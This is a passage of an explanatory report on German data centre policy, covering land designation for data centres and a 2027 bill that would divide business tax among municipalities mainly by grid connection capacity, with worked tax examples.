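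The register is the weakest route but also the quickest. Bavaria set up something similar in October 2025, a contact point that helps data centre investors find land. It has received around 125 enquiries, according to the Bayerische Staatszeitung. When there were about 115, the state government regarded some 15 as concrete projects and could not say whether they would go ahead. These figures show interest in the service, but not that it leads to more data centres.

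### Frankfurt's zones

Frankfurt has gone further than the federal government in designating land. The city has divided its commercial land into zones it considers suitable for data centres and areas from which it wants to exclude them. It aims to concentrate new data centres around the existing clusters and keep the remaining commercial land for other businesses, which would struggle to match the prices data centre operators pay.

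Most importantly, the city wants to rule out new data centres outside the suitable zones, even in commercial areas where they would otherwise be allowed. A planning concept does not bind landowners directly, so the city has to write the ban into its development plans. Where an older plan still permits data centres, the city must change it and can impose a development freeze in the meantime. Developers still need the usual permits inside the zones.

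Frankfurt designates land because too many developers want to build there, whereas the federal government wants to attract more. Designation can serve either purpose. Latham & Watkins has complained that Frankfurt's rules make new buildings practically impossible even in the priority areas. The firm was arguing for its clients' interests and may have exaggerated, but the federal plan carries a similar risk. If councils treat preferred areas as the only places where data centres belong, designation could reduce the land available for them.

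This may benefit residents and other businesses. A council might find it easier to approve a large project in one area if it can promise that no others will follow elsewhere. The federal concept would have to state whether councils may use it this way.

### France and the United Kingdom

The government partly justifies preferred areas by citing experience in other countries, but does not name them. France and the United Kingdom have both gone further than Germany, in different ways.

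At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, the French government presented 35 sites as ready for data centres, totalling about 1,200 hectares. They average 34 hectares, more than twice the size of the site in Groß-Gerau. The government later added more sites to the list. For some of the largest sites, the programme also includes faster grid connections from the transmission operator RTE.

The state-owned power company EDF also offered four plots of its own land, with about two gigawatts of grid capacity in total. It chose the operator OpCore for one, a former power station site at Montereau, south-east of Paris. The German government has something similar in mind for brownfields. But EDF owned the land and could choose a developer itself, while the German federal government would have to persuade private owners.

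The British government began its AI Growth Zones programme in January 2025 and received more than 200 expressions of interest. A year later it had named five zones: Culham in Oxfordshire, north-east England, north Wales, south Wales and Lanarkshire in Scotland. It asked that applicants have access to at least 500 megawatts of power by 2030, nearly three times the capacity planned in Groß-Gerau. Local authorities and investors could apply together, so the programme largely selected places that wanted a data centre.

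British ministers can also approve or refuse a data centre in England themselves, which German ministers cannot do. In May 2025 the government approved one at Abbots Langley, north-west of London, after the local council had refused it.

By early 2026 both programmes had mainly produced investment announcements, and it was too early to judge them by the capacity in operation. It is also hard to say how much of the investment would have come without them. Germany could still adopt the British practice of inviting applications. This would require no power over councils, because only willing municipalities would apply, and grid operators could check the available grid capacity before the government named any sites. Copying the ministers' power to approve a project against a council's wishes would require a major change to German planning law.

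### Soil, other people's rights and the grid

Brownfields are often less ready for construction than they look. Hog and Frieser advise buyers to check for contaminated soil, third-party rights and protected historic buildings. Under German soil protection law, an owner can be liable for contamination that somebody else caused, so a developer who buys the land may have to pay for the clean-up. A former factory site may still have tenants, or pipelines that another company has the right to use. If the old halls are protected, the developer may not be able to demolish them.

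Wildlife also moves into abandoned sites, and the lizards at Nierstein would have had to be relocated even if the federal government had designated the land. The government could reduce the risk by checking a site's soil, ownership and wildlife before designating it, but it has not set aside money for this.

Competition for electricity is a greater problem, because a site with a strong grid connection is valuable to other users too. Bavaria's economics ministry says a data centre can be ready in about six months under favourable conditions, but may take several years if the grid has to be expanded first. It regularly sees the grid connection as the main cause of delay. The industry federation BDI told the digital ministry that neither faster permits nor better access to electricity would bring tangible results without the other. Luther adds that many regions do not have enough capacity, and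 new procedures cannot change that without substantial expansion of the grid.

Designation also depends on the consent of the municipalities. According to Hog and Frieser, it requires local acceptance, a basis in regional planning and coordinated infrastructure, which are lacking in large parts of Germany. Acceptance is not assured because, according to Luther, many municipalities would rather give their scarce commercial land to other types of business. The government hopes to change this with a larger share of the business tax, but this would not address a town's objections to the building itself.

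The measure may come too late for the 2030 target. If the government presents its concept in March 2027 and a council immediately starts a development plan that takes two years, the plan would be ready in spring 2029. An emissions permit could take another year, delaying construction until spring 2030. Some steps can overlap, and a site that already has a suitable plan could save the first two years. But for land that still needs zoning, most of the benefit would come after 2030. The quickest gains would therefore come from existing industrial zones with spare grid capacity, if grid operators and municipalities can find them.

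### What had changed by December 2026

Nothing indicates that the government had published a list of preferred areas or a finished concept by early December 2026. It had promised only to start every measure by March 2027, so it was not yet late.

The most important legal change under way is a general reform of the Federal Building Code. The cabinet approved the bill on 27 May and planned for it to take effect on 1 January 2027 (Kriese 2026, *Die BauGB-Novelle 2026*). According to the explanatory text published by the Bundestag, the bill implements decisions by the governing coalition and agreements with the states on faster planning. Parliament first debated it on 25 June. The bill mainly aims to promote housing construction, according to CMS's *BauGB-Novelle Schnellere Bauleitplanung und mehr Digitalisierung*, but its new procedures would also apply to development plans for data centres.

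The bill would make the first consultation of residents, on the preliminary draft, optional. It would also require the town to consult residents and public authorities on the full draft at the same time. The Bundesrat doubts that this would save time. If the authorities find serious mistakes, the town may have to change the draft and consult everyone again.

For a disputed data centre, dropping the first consultation could lose more time than it saves. Residents would see the project only once the design was well advanced, when changes are expensive for the developer. Opponents in Bad Vilbel and Groß-Gerau organised before there was a final plan. The bill would still allow a town to hold the early consultation, which would be wise if the town wants to build support.

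The bill also sets target deadlines for completing plans. Municipalities that miss them would have to publish the reasons. The Bundesrat wants to delete this rule because delays usually have substantive reasons. It also fears that developers could use the deadlines to pressure municipalities in contract negotiations. This objection is serious for data centres, because a small town may need time to negotiate over heat, water and noise with a company investing billions.

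In August, Bitkom (2026) was still asking for stronger measures. It proposed that the law temporarily recognise data centres as being in the overriding public interest, a status the expansion of telecommunications networks already has. Authorities would then have to give data centres more weight against competing interests and might not have to explain approvals in as much detail. The status could, for example, help a developer obtain an exemption from rules protecting species or historic buildings. But it would not give anyone a right to a development plan, so a council could still refuse one.

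Individual states could also change their own building codes. Bavaria's economics ministry told members of the state parliament that it plans no such changes for standardised or modular data centres. It is concentrating on substations, local grids and faster connections.

The European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act on 3 June 2026. It aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years, with investment of around 200 billion euros, most of it private. According to Hog and Frieser, data centres that use European chips or are especially energy-efficient would have priority for grid connections. The European Parliament and the member states still had to agree to the act. Because priority would depend on a data centre's equipment rather than its location, an efficient project outside a German preferred area could get a grid connection before one inside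 it, unless the two sets of rules were coordinated.

A separate EU proposal would speed up environmental assessments. It was still going through the legislative process in July, when the Bundesrat warned the government against adopting parts of it early. The German states had criticised its likely effects on local planning.

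## Why do host municipalities receive so little business tax today?

Host municipalities receive little business tax because the law divides an operator's tax base among municipalities according to the wages paid in each, and a data centre employs very few people. The data centre's land area, electricity use and profit do not affect the division. An operator with its main office elsewhere therefore pays most of its business tax outside the host municipality.

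The business tax brought municipalities about 69 billion euros in 2025, after they passed on a share to the federal government and the states. This was nearly half of their tax revenue, according to Beznoska, Hentze and Kauder (2026), in *Eine Reform der Gewerbesteuer für tragfähige Kommunalfinanzen*. The three economists point out that 3 percent of firms pay most of the tax, while more than half contribute very little. Revenue also fell sharply in the crisis years of 2009 and 2020. A town with one large taxpayer can therefore gain or lose much of its budget when that firm's profits rise or fall.

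### From profit to tax bill

The tax office starts with a firm's profit and makes some additions and deductions that apply only to the business tax. It multiplies the result by 3.5 percent, a rate that applies throughout Germany, to get the base amount. After the division by wages, each municipality applies its multiplier to its part:

*Business tax in a municipality = taxable profit × 3.5% × (wages paid there ÷ wages paid at all the firm's German sites) × municipal multiplier*

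A municipality with a multiplier of 400 percent charges four times its share of the base amount, so a firm with all its premises there pays 14 percent of its taxable profit. The average multiplier is above 400 percent, according to Beznoska and colleagues. In early 2026 the cabinet approved raising the legal minimum from 200 to 280 percent to limit tax competition between municipalities.

A training exercise by DATEV, an accounting software company, covers an ordinary firm with its main site in Villingen-Schwenningen and a branch in Freiburg. Excluding apprentices' pay, wages are about 436,000 euros at the main site and 198,000 euros at the branch, so Freiburg gets 31 percent of the base amount. For a firm like this, wages are a reasonable guide to each town's share of the business.

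### Why the law counts wages

The division is meant to make a firm help pay for the costs it causes in each municipality. The Federal Fiscal Court (Bundesfinanzhof), Germany's highest tax court, has inferred from the law that these costs come mainly from the workforce. The court reasoned that employees and their families need roads, schools, hospitals and old people's homes, according to *Zerlegung des Steuermessbetrages der Gewerbesteuer* (2025), a paper by parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages.

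Counting wages is also simple, because the tax office does not have to work out how much profit each site earned. That would be difficult for a cloud company that serves one customer from several data centres. Parliament accepted rough results in exchange for this simplicity.

By this logic, the small payment to a data centre's host is justified, because twenty or thirty employees need few school places. But a data centre also takes up land that the municipality could have offered to other firms, and its buildings and generators may disturb the neighbours. The wage rule does not account for either effect.

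### An operator with its headquarters in a city

Suppose an operator makes a taxable profit of 100 million euros, which gives a base amount of 3.5 million. It has its headquarters in a city and its only data centre in a village.

| | City with the headquarters | Village with the data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | €9 million | €1 million |
| Share of wages | 90% | 10% |
| Part of the base amount | €3.15 million | €350,000 |
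| Municipal multiplier | 460% | 400% |
| Business tax | €14.49 million | €1.4 million |

The village receives just under 9 percent of the 15.89 million euros that the operator pays in total. Its share would be the same even if the data centre earned almost all of the profit, because the split does not depend on where a firm earns its money.

The city would receive all the tax only if the operator paid no wages at the data centre, for instance because it ran the building remotely and left the on-site work to contractors. In a similar case before the Düsseldorf tax court, the tax office had assigned a pipeline company's whole base amount to the town from which the company was run, because it paid no wages elsewhere along the network, according to PwC Deutschland's *Zerlegung des Gewerbesteuer-Messbetrags beim Betrieb eines Rohrleitungsnetzes* (2024). The Federal Fiscal Court set the Düsseldorf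 court's judgment aside in May 2024 on procedural grounds, so it did not settle whether such a result is fair.

The village's revenue also depends on decisions unrelated to the data centre. If the operator doubled its wage bill in the city to 18 million euros and its profit stayed the same, the village's share would fall from 10 to about 5 percent, and its revenue would fall from 1.4 million euros to around 740,000.

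A higher multiplier would not help the village much. Raising it from 400 to 440 percent would bring in 140,000 euros more from the operator, but every other business in the village would also pay the higher rate.

### Few staff and modest profits

The most detailed evidence on real operators comes from the consultancy Baker Tilly's *Garantiezahlungen und Gewerbesteuer bei Ansiedlungsvorhaben von Hyperscale-Rechenzentren* (2024). The economics ministry of North Rhine-Westphalia commissioned the report because it wanted to bring very large data centres to the Rhenish lignite district. Baker Tilly expects a cloud company's data centre to have about 20 to 30 employees, while a feasibility study for the region estimated around 50 for a very large one. Most people on site work in security, maintenance and cleaning. Sales and administrative staff, who generally earn more, tend to work at the headquarters.

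Baker Tilly also examined the published accounts of several operators. Three of them show how much the number of employees varies with the business model:

| Company | Data centres in Germany | Profit before tax | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equinix (Germany), 2019 | 10 sites | €33.0 million | 308 |
| InterXion Deutschland, 2020 | 15 in Frankfurt, 2 in Düsseldorf | €7.7 million | 203 |
| Microsoft Deutschland MCIO, 2019/20 | Frankfurt, Berlin and Magdeburg regions | €6.3 million | 20 |

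Equinix and InterXion employed their sales and administrative staff in the same company that ran the data centres, so a large part of the wages, and therefore of the tax, probably went to the town with the main office. Microsoft's company had only 20 employees. Its host municipalities may have received a larger share of the tax, but its profit was much smaller than Equinix's.

At an average multiplier of 490 percent, Microsoft's company would have owed about 1.1 million euros in business tax, split among municipalities in three regions. Baker Tilly puts the average for a small or medium-sized firm at 254,000 euros. A single data centre can therefore pay more than one such firm, but several such firms would fit on the same land and would probably pay more together. The accounts predate the current AI boom, so today's profits may be very different.

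Low tax revenue also seems to have a second cause, unrelated to wages. Microsoft's German company earned its entire revenue from a sister company in Ireland, which covered its costs and added a margin. Equinix had a comparable arrangement with a Dutch company. Customers paid the foreign company, so only part of the money earned with the German data centres counted as profit in Germany. Baker Tilly considers such arrangements fairly common. A new rule for dividing the base amount could not recover any of this money, because the base amount is calculated only from profit taxable in Germany.

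Depreciation also reduces taxable profit in the early years. Firms can write off up to 30 percent a year on movable equipment bought between July 2025 and the end of 2027, which the federal government lists among the tax advantages for data centres. The host municipality therefore receives less business tax at first and more later, unless the operator keeps replacing its equipment.

### When there is nothing to divide

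An operator with a single site pays all its business tax there. If the company in the example also had its offices in the village, the village would receive 14 million euros, ten times as much.

A larger group can achieve something similar by setting up a separate company for each data centre, with its registered office in the host municipality. The company then has its own profit and its own base amount, and the whole base amount goes to the host. Operators have apparently done this in several places, according to a December 2024 paper by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages. The district of Groß-Gerau and the regional association around Frankfurt both recommend it in their guides for municipalities.

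Suppose the operator in the example moves its data centre into such a company, which then earns 40 million of the 100 million euros in profit. The village would receive 5.6 million euros instead of 1.4 million, and the city's revenue would fall to 9.66 million. The operator would save 630,000 euros because the village has the lower multiplier.

This solution has several weaknesses. The group sets the new company's profit through the price it pays for the company's services. If the managers run the company from the city, the city may count as a second site and claim a share. If the company belongs to a tax group (Organschaft), the tax office treats it as part of the parent company and again divides the base amount among municipalities according to wages. A tax group requires an agreement to transfer profits to the parent. Baker Tilly found such an agreement in the accounts of a fourth operator,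 a Kyndryl company that then belonged to IBM.

A municipality can ask for a separate company when it negotiates with a developer, but it cannot prevent the group from reorganising later. If the separate company runs several data centres, their host municipalities divide its base amount in proportion to wages, but at least the municipality where the group has its headquarters gets no share.

### How wind and solar farms got their own rule

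Wind farms posed the same problem long before data centres did. A wind turbine takes up land and changes the view but has no permanent staff. Parliament eventually created a special rule for wind farms and changed it several times.

| Period | How the tax office divided the base amount | Which installations |
|---|---|---|
| Until 2007 | 50% by wages, 50% by the book value of fixed assets | Wind, as an administrative practice |
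| From the 2007 ruling until 2008 | 100% by wages | Wind |
| 2009 to 2020 | 30% by wages, 70% by the book value of tangible fixed assets other than office equipment | Wind; solar from 2013, with a transition for older plants |
| Since 2021 | 10% by wages, 90% by installed capacity | Wind and solar |
| Since 2025 | 10% by wages, 90% by installed capacity | Energy storage as well |

State tax authorities used the half-and-half split without an explicit basis in the law. According to the wind energy association BWE, about half of the tax went to the municipality with the operator's office and the other half to the one with the turbines. The Federal Fiscal Court rejected this practice on 4 April 2007. The municipality in the case had complained that heavy transports had damaged its roads, but the court did not consider this burden serious and unusual enough to justify a different division.

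The court was just as strict about the turbines' effects on the landscape, house prices and tourism, arguing that these mainly concern residents' quality of life and do not directly cost the municipality money. The tax authorities then applied the ruling to wind farms in general. According to a Bundestag paper from August 2008, members of parliament asked the government that summer why the ruling had been applied so broadly, and warned that the same problem was apparently arising with solar plants.

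Parliament responded with the first special rule, which applied from 2009. It discussed including other kinds of power generation, but not other businesses that need a lot of land. If it had chosen a general rule for such businesses, data centres might already be covered.

Under the 2009 rule, a turbine counted for less in the division of the tax each year, because its book value fell as the operator wrote it off. A wind farm often makes its highest taxable profits late in its life, when the depreciation is over, but by then its turbines hardly counted. If the operator had built new wind farms elsewhere, the tax shifted to the municipalities that hosted them.

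With a law of 3 June 2021 (Bundesrat, 2024), parliament therefore switched to installed capacity, the maximum electrical output of the turbines or solar panels. Capacity stays the same over the life of the installation, so the host municipality benefits in the long term, according to LEKA MV (2024), the energy agency of Mecklenburg-Vorpommern. If the operator pays all its wages at its office and has all its turbines in one village, the village now gets 90 percent of the base amount. For solar plants approved by 30 June 2013, a transitional rule applied until 2023, according to slides by the state's finance ministry that LEKA MV (2022) published.

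The special rule covers only firms that do nothing else. A factory with solar panels on its roof still divides its base amount among municipalities according to wages. Otherwise the panels would determine where the tax on the factory's whole profit went, even if they earned only a tiny part of that profit. The same problem arises with a company that runs a data centre alongside other businesses.

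In November 2023 the states' finance ministries agreed that large batteries could fall under the wind and solar rule if they stored only wind and solar power, according to Bayerischer Landkreistag's *Gleich lautende Erlasse der obersten Finanzbehörden der Länder zur Zerlegung bei Batteriegroßspeicheranlagen* (2023). In June 2024 the Bundesrat asked for a much broader special rule, covering further installations that generate, convert, transport or store renewable energy, but Parliament created one only for storage, in a law of 2 December 2024.

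The government justified the storage rule partly by the need for local acceptance, because batteries change the look of a place and make noise. Parliament had thus gone well beyond the original idea of covering the costs of a workforce, and was using the division of the tax to encourage municipalities to accept installations it wanted for other reasons. The argument for data centres is much the same.

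### The exceptions for individual cases

Section 33 of the Business Tax Act (Gewerbesteuergesetz) contains two exceptions that any firm can use, including a data centre operator. The tax office must choose a more suitable yardstick for dividing the tax if the usual one leads to an obviously unfair result. The municipalities and the firm can also agree on a division themselves.

The courts interpret the fairness clause very narrowly. Dividing the tax by wages is always somewhat unfair, so the clause applies only if special circumstances in the individual case make the result clearly worse than usual. A large site with few employees is not enough, even if the firm pays no wages there and the municipality therefore gets nothing. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste, high electricity consumption has apparently never been enough either. A further argument against applying the clause to data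 centres is that the municipality can use their waste heat.

The data centre operator Yorizon nevertheless wants to use this clause. Its *Zerlegung der Gewerbesteuer gemäß § 33 GewStG* (2026), an entry in parliament's lobby register dated 1 September, proposes dividing the company's base amount 10 percent by each site's wages and 90 percent by its electricity consumption. Wind farms have the same ratio, but the proposal's legal prospects look poor because electricity consumption does not in itself cost a municipality anything, and the Federal Fiscal Court did not consider even damaged roads sufficient grounds.

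A company has a reason to campaign over which town receives its taxes, because it needs the goodwill of the municipalities where it wants to build. How the tax is divided changes the company's own bill only where the municipalities' multipliers differ.

An agreement under the second clause looks easier. It binds the tax office, and the parties can reach it even after the office has issued a different decision. In 1968 the Federal Fiscal Court approved an agreement with a transport company that served several municipalities, reasoning that the parties could best achieve a fair division.

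The practical obstacle is that the city with the headquarters must also agree. If the city and the village in the example split the base amount equally, the village would receive 7 million euros, 5.6 million more than today. The operator would save 840,000 euros because the village's multiplier is lower. The city would lose 6.44 million euros, so it has little reason to agree unless the operator offers it something in return or threatens to leave.

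Lawyers also disagree about whether an agreement is valid if the usual division is not obviously unfair. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste, most commentators think it is. Baker Tilly sees a considerable risk that the Federal Fiscal Court would rule such an agreement unlawful, in which case the tax office would have to divide the base amount by wages. The consultancy therefore advised municipalities to negotiate guarantee payments outside tax law instead.

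The two assessments are closer than they seem, because the research service describes what the law probably allows, whereas Baker Tilly was advising municipalities that would have to rely on the money for decades. Baker Tilly's more cautious advice is the better guide for a town planning its budget, especially since a city that loses revenue could later elect a council that wants to challenge the agreement.

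### What parliament's research service found

In a December 2024 paper responding to a question about tax incentives for municipalities that host data centres, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste research service concluded that such incentives are very limited under current law. Without an agreement under section 33 or a separate local company, the wages a company pays in each municipality determine how its business tax is divided. Municipalities therefore tend to emphasise other benefits, such as waste heat for the local heating network.

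The research service also looked at other European countries. Among those with a comparable tax, it found none that used it to give municipalities an incentive to attract data centres. Some of their systems would be no better for a host municipality than Germany's:

- Austria's municipalities tax wages directly, so a building with few employees brings in little.
- Italy taxes firms' net production and divides it among the regions by wages. The regions then pass on a share to their municipalities.
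- Hungary divides its local business tax by staff costs, fixed assets or both, depending on the size of the firm. Counting assets should favour a municipality with an expensive data centre.
- Spain's tax generally goes to the municipality where the business premises are.

France also had a comparable tax, on the value that firms add, but planned at the time to abolish it in 2027. Most of the other countries, including Ireland, the Netherlands and Sweden, have nothing similar. According to the German government, these three have more data centre capacity than Germany relative to the size of their economies. Countries can evidently attract data centres without a local tax on profits, although these three also differ from Germany in their electricity supply and planning law.

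The research service saw no fundamental constitutional objection to a special rule for data centres modelled on the one for wind farms. The Basic Law guarantees municipalities a tax linked to local economic strength, with a multiplier they set themselves, but not a particular amount of revenue. A city that lost money because parliament changed how the tax is divided would therefore struggle to challenge the law, provided the change was proportionate. The change could hurt a small town that depends on one operator's headquarters, but the research service did not think it would infringe the core of municipal self-government.

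Critics in the legal literature argue that every new exception gives other municipalities, such as those crossed by new power lines, a reason to demand one. Under current law, municipalities that have only power lines or pipelines passing through them get no share of the tax, and section 33 cannot change that.

The warning was reasonable. In June 2024 the Bundesrat had already asked for a rule that would include the transport of renewable energy, and in November 2025 the research service answered a question from parliament about power lines. But the case for power lines is weaker than the case for data centres, at least where the only equipment in a municipality is a cable, because a data centre occupies a whole site that the municipality could have given to another taxpayer. In the 2027 tax bill, the government decided to accept the risk of further demands and give data centres their own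 rule.

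## What would the new rule for dividing the tax change?

The new rule would send most of a data centre operator's business tax to the municipalities where its data centres stand. The tax office would divide nine tenths of the operator's base amount according to the electrical capacity of its sites and one tenth according to wages. In the example of the operator with its headquarters in a city and its only data centre in a village, the village's revenue would rise from 1.4 to 12.74 million euros a year. The rule would raise no additional tax, so the village would gain at the city's expense.

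### How "examine" became a bill

The Deutscher Landkreistag, which represents Germany's counties, and the Deutscher Städte- und Gemeindebund, which mainly represents smaller towns and villages, had already asked for such a rule when they commented on the draft Annual Tax Act 2026, a law that bundles many smaller tax changes. The government left their proposal out of that draft. In their *Gemeinsame Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf eines Einkommensteuerreformgesetzes 2027* (2026), they find this hard to understand, because a change to the business tax would have fitted better in the Annual Tax Act than in an income tax reform.

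On 2 July 2026, the coalition committee of the governing parties CDU, CSU and SPD agreed on a programme for economic recovery and employment. According to eco, the decision to introduce the special rule for data centres came from this agreement. Less than four months earlier, there had only been a promise to examine the idea.

The finance ministry published its official draft on 18 August, after an earlier version had leaked. By then it had removed new revenue-raising measures that the coalition had not agreed on, according to the tax consultancy WTS's *TaxWeekly 27 2026* (2026). The cabinet approved the bill on 2 September, according to the financial news site FinanzNachrichten's *Kabinett beschließt Einkommensteuerreform* (2026).

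That left industry and municipalities two weeks to influence the text. Bitkom asked for a different basis for dividing the tax, and the municipal associations wanted a wider scope and a later evaluation. The cabinet adopted none of these changes.

On 4 September the government sent the bill to the Bundesrat as paper 507/26. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Einkommensteuerreformgesetzes 2027* (2026) mostly concerns income tax. It would raise tax-free allowances and child benefit, and introduce a top rate of 47 percent on income from 280,000 euros. The government marked the bill as particularly urgent because the new income tax rates need some preparation before taking effect on 1 January 2027. The data centre rule benefits from this fast timetable but depends on the outcome of a much larger argument about income tax.

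The Bundestag scheduled the first reading of the income tax reform bill for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Erste Lesung des Einkommensteuerreformgesetzes*). The Bundesrat's opinion asked for changes to the taxation of pay supplements, as Leersch reported on 30 October (2026, *Bundesrat verlangt Änderungen bei Zuschlagsbesteuerung*). The Bundestag's Finance Committee heard experts on 4 November, and some strongly criticised the reform (Leersch, 2026, *Sachverständige kritisieren die Einkommensteuerreform*).

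After such a hearing, the committee recommends a final text, the Bundestag votes on it, and the Bundesrat must then consent. The committee can change a bill considerably before recommending it. It amended the Annual Tax Act 2026 before the vote scheduled for 12 November (Leersch 2026, *Entscheidung über Jahressteuergesetz 2026 und Änderung der Abgabenordnung*). The final rule for data centres may therefore differ from the cabinet's version.

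On 2 December Thomas Jarzombek, parliamentary state secretary at the digital ministry, announced in Potsdam that municipalities with new data centres would receive a direct share of the tax revenue from those centres. The aim was to increase acceptance among residents, according to the news agency dpa-AFX. The cabinet's version also covers existing data centres.

### What the clause says

The bill adds a fourth number to section 29(1) of the Business Tax Act, which contains the rules for dividing the base amount. The new number applies to firms that exclusively operate data centres. For these firms, the tax office would work out each municipality's share as follows:

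*Share of the base amount = 1/10 × (wages paid there ÷ wages at all sites) + 9/10 × (connection capacity there ÷ connection capacity at all sites)*

The municipality would then apply its own multiplier, as it does today.

The clause refers to "non-redundant" connection capacity. Many data centres have a second power line in case the first fails. If a site has two 100-megawatt lines and needs only one to run at full load, its non-redundant capacity is 100 megawatts. Emergency generators do not count either, because they are not part of the grid connection.

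In the explanatory memorandum, the Bundesregierung defines this capacity as the maximum that the operator has agreed by contract with the grid operator or energy supplier. The full amount counts, regardless of how many servers the data centre has or how much electricity they actually consume.

A data centre must also have at least 500 kilowatts of installed information technology capacity. This threshold excludes many server rooms and small data centres, but no project large enough to cause local disputes. The definition comes from a planned amendment to the Energy Efficiency Act, which the government expects to take effect before parliament finishes work on the tax bill. If the amendment were delayed, the tax clause would refer to a definition that did not yet exist.

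The rule would first apply to the 2027 tax year. The bill contains no transition period for municipalities that lose revenue, although parliament included a transition period for older solar plants when it created a special rule for them.

The clause slightly favours headquarters in one respect, because it counts the connection capacity at all of a firm's premises, which would include an office building with its own grid contract. If the city office in the example had a connection of 1 megawatt and the village data centre one of 100 megawatts, this would bring the city about 140,000 euros a year.

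### Why the government chose one tenth and nine tenths

The government argues that it needs municipalities to provide land for data centres, but that the present rule gives them little reason to do so. It says the burdens on host municipalities include large buildings, land use, noise and high demand for energy and water. Because data centres are so automated, these municipalities often get no share of the tax.

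This justification differs from that of the wage rule, which is based on the costs of a workforce. Few of the listed burdens directly cost a municipality money, but the government wants to compensate the host for them because it needs the host's cooperation.

The memorandum's only explanation for the ratio is the general statement that one tenth for wages and nine tenths for capacity take account of both the headquarters and the host municipalities. The government took the ratio from the rule for wind turbines, solar plants and energy storage, which need almost no staff on site, but a large data centre may have 20 to 50 employees.

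The choice of ratio matters a great deal. Parliament could also have used the half-and-half split that tax authorities once applied to wind farms, or the 30 to 70 split that followed it, in each case with connection capacity in place of asset values. The example produces these results:

| Division of the base amount | Village's share | Village's revenue | City's revenue | Operator's total bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
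| Wages only (today) | 10% | €1.40 million | €14.49 million | €15.89 million |
| 50% wages, 50% capacity | 55% | €7.70 million | €7.25 million | €14.95 million |
| 30% wages, 70% capacity | 73% | €10.22 million | €4.35 million | €14.57 million |
| 10% wages, 90% capacity (the bill) | 91% | €12.74 million | €1.45 million | €14.19 million |

Even an equal split would give the village more than five times its current revenue and leave the city with half of what it receives now. The city has a reasonable claim to more than the bill would give it, since 90 percent of the wages are paid there and its schools and roads serve most of the workforce. The argument for giving the village nine tenths is mainly political, because a village council can more easily defend a large building to its residents with 12.74 million euros than with 7.7 million.

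The government expects the change to cause hardly any administrative work. It argues that operators would not have to report anything new, because the tax office would only apply a different formula to information it already receives. This seems optimistic, because an operator whose tax is now divided by wages would have to state the contracted capacity of each site, and the tax office would have to check it. But operators already have documents showing both wages and contracted capacity, so the extra work should be modest.

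The government plans no evaluation because it expects the bill to have no significant effect on administrative costs. Whether host municipalities receive more money is a separate question, which could be checked after two or three years using the tax offices' own figures.

### The village and the city

The operator's taxable profit of 100 million euros gives a base amount of 3.5 million euros. Under the bill, the tax office divides one tenth of this, 350,000 euros, between the city and the village in proportion to wages, so the city receives 315,000 euros and the village 35,000. The other nine tenths, 3.15 million euros, go to the village because the operator's only data centre is there.

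The village therefore has 3.185 million euros of the base amount and applies its multiplier of 400 percent to it. The city applies its multiplier of 460 percent to the remaining 315,000 euros and receives 1.449 million euros, losing 90 percent of its revenue from this operator.

The village gains 11.34 million euros, but the city loses 13.04 million. The operator keeps the difference of 1.7 million because the village's lower multiplier now applies to most of its profit. If the village's multiplier were higher than the city's, the operator would pay more than before.

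The village could claim the operator's saving for itself by raising its multiplier. The operator would not pay more than it does today until the multiplier passed about 453 percent, but the village's other businesses would pay the higher rate too.

The village's multiplier would matter far more under the new rule. Raising it from 400 to 440 percent would bring in almost 1.3 million euros more from this operator, compared with only 140,000 under the wage rule.

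This also gives operators a stronger reason to look for municipalities with low multipliers. At present, the operator in the example would save only 420,000 euros a year by building in a village with a multiplier of 280 percent, the planned legal minimum, instead of one with 400 percent. Under the new rule it would save 3.8 million. Municipalities that want a data centre could start to undercut each other, and the operator would then keep some of the money meant for them. Grid capacity limits this competition, because an operator cannot build in a low-tax village if it can't get power there.

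### Reserved or built capacity?

Bitkom supports the aim of the rule but objects to dividing the tax by contracted connection capacity. In *Referentenentwurf eines EStReformG 2027* (2026), it asks parliament to use rated IT load instead. The choice of measure matters only for operators with at least two data centres. If an operator has just one, as in the village example, the host municipality gets the full nine tenths either way, apart from any small amount for offices.

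Bitkom mainly argues that operators often reserve grid capacity many years before they use it. An operator might have a contract for 1 gigawatt but have built only 250 megawatts of data centre capacity, with the rest to follow in stages. The tax office would still count the full gigawatt from the start.

Suppose the same operator has a second, fully built data centre in another town, with a contract for 250 megawatts. Dividing the nine tenths by contracted capacity gives the first town 80 percent and the second 20 percent, while dividing it by rated IT load gives each town half. The two methods give the same result only when the first site is complete.

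With a base amount of 3.5 million euros and a multiplier of 400 percent in both towns, the nine tenths are worth 12.6 million euros a year. The second town would receive these amounts from them:

| Built at the larger site | Split by contracted capacity | Second town receives | Split by rated IT load | Second town receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 MW | 80 / 20 | €2.52 million | 50 / 50 | €6.30 million |
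| 500 MW | 80 / 20 | €2.52 million | 67 / 33 | €4.20 million |
| 750 MW | 80 / 20 | €2.52 million | 75 / 25 | €3.15 million |
| 1,000 MW | 80 / 20 | €2.52 million | 80 / 20 | €2.52 million |

For simplicity, the table treats connection capacity and rated IT load as equal at a finished site, although the connection must be larger because it also supplies the cooling. The table also holds the operator's profit constant, but the profit would probably rise as the operator built more.

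In the first stage, the second town would lose 3.78 million euros a year because of land on which the operator has not yet built anything. This fits badly with the government's reasons for the rule, since that land does not yet create noise, use water or spoil the view.

The German government defends contracted capacity as clear, objectively verifiable and practical. A grid contract contains a single figure that both parties have agreed on. The grid operator has its own interest in getting that figure right, because it must keep the capacity available.

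Bitkom replies that rated IT load is just as easy to document. EU law already defines it, and operators set it when they design a data centre. For new buildings and extensions, the figure is normally in the permit documents, so the municipality has it too. The federal government also uses rated IT load for its capacity targets.

These documents are somewhat weaker evidence than a grid contract, because the operator or its planners write them and the finished building may differ from the intended design. A tax office would also have to decide when each stage of construction begins to count. These problems look solvable, since the tax office must check the installed IT power anyway, at least for small data centres, to see whether they reach the 500-kilowatt threshold.

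Rated IT load does not measure where an operator earns its profit either, because a finished but empty hall would count in full. Yorizon's proposal to divide the tax by electricity consumption would avoid this problem, but the shares would then change every year with server use.

Efficiency makes another, smaller difference. If two data centres can each supply 100 megawatts to their servers, but one needs a 150-megawatt connection and the other needs only 120 because it cools more efficiently, a split by contracted capacity would give the host of the less efficient site 56 percent, while a split by rated IT load would give each host half.

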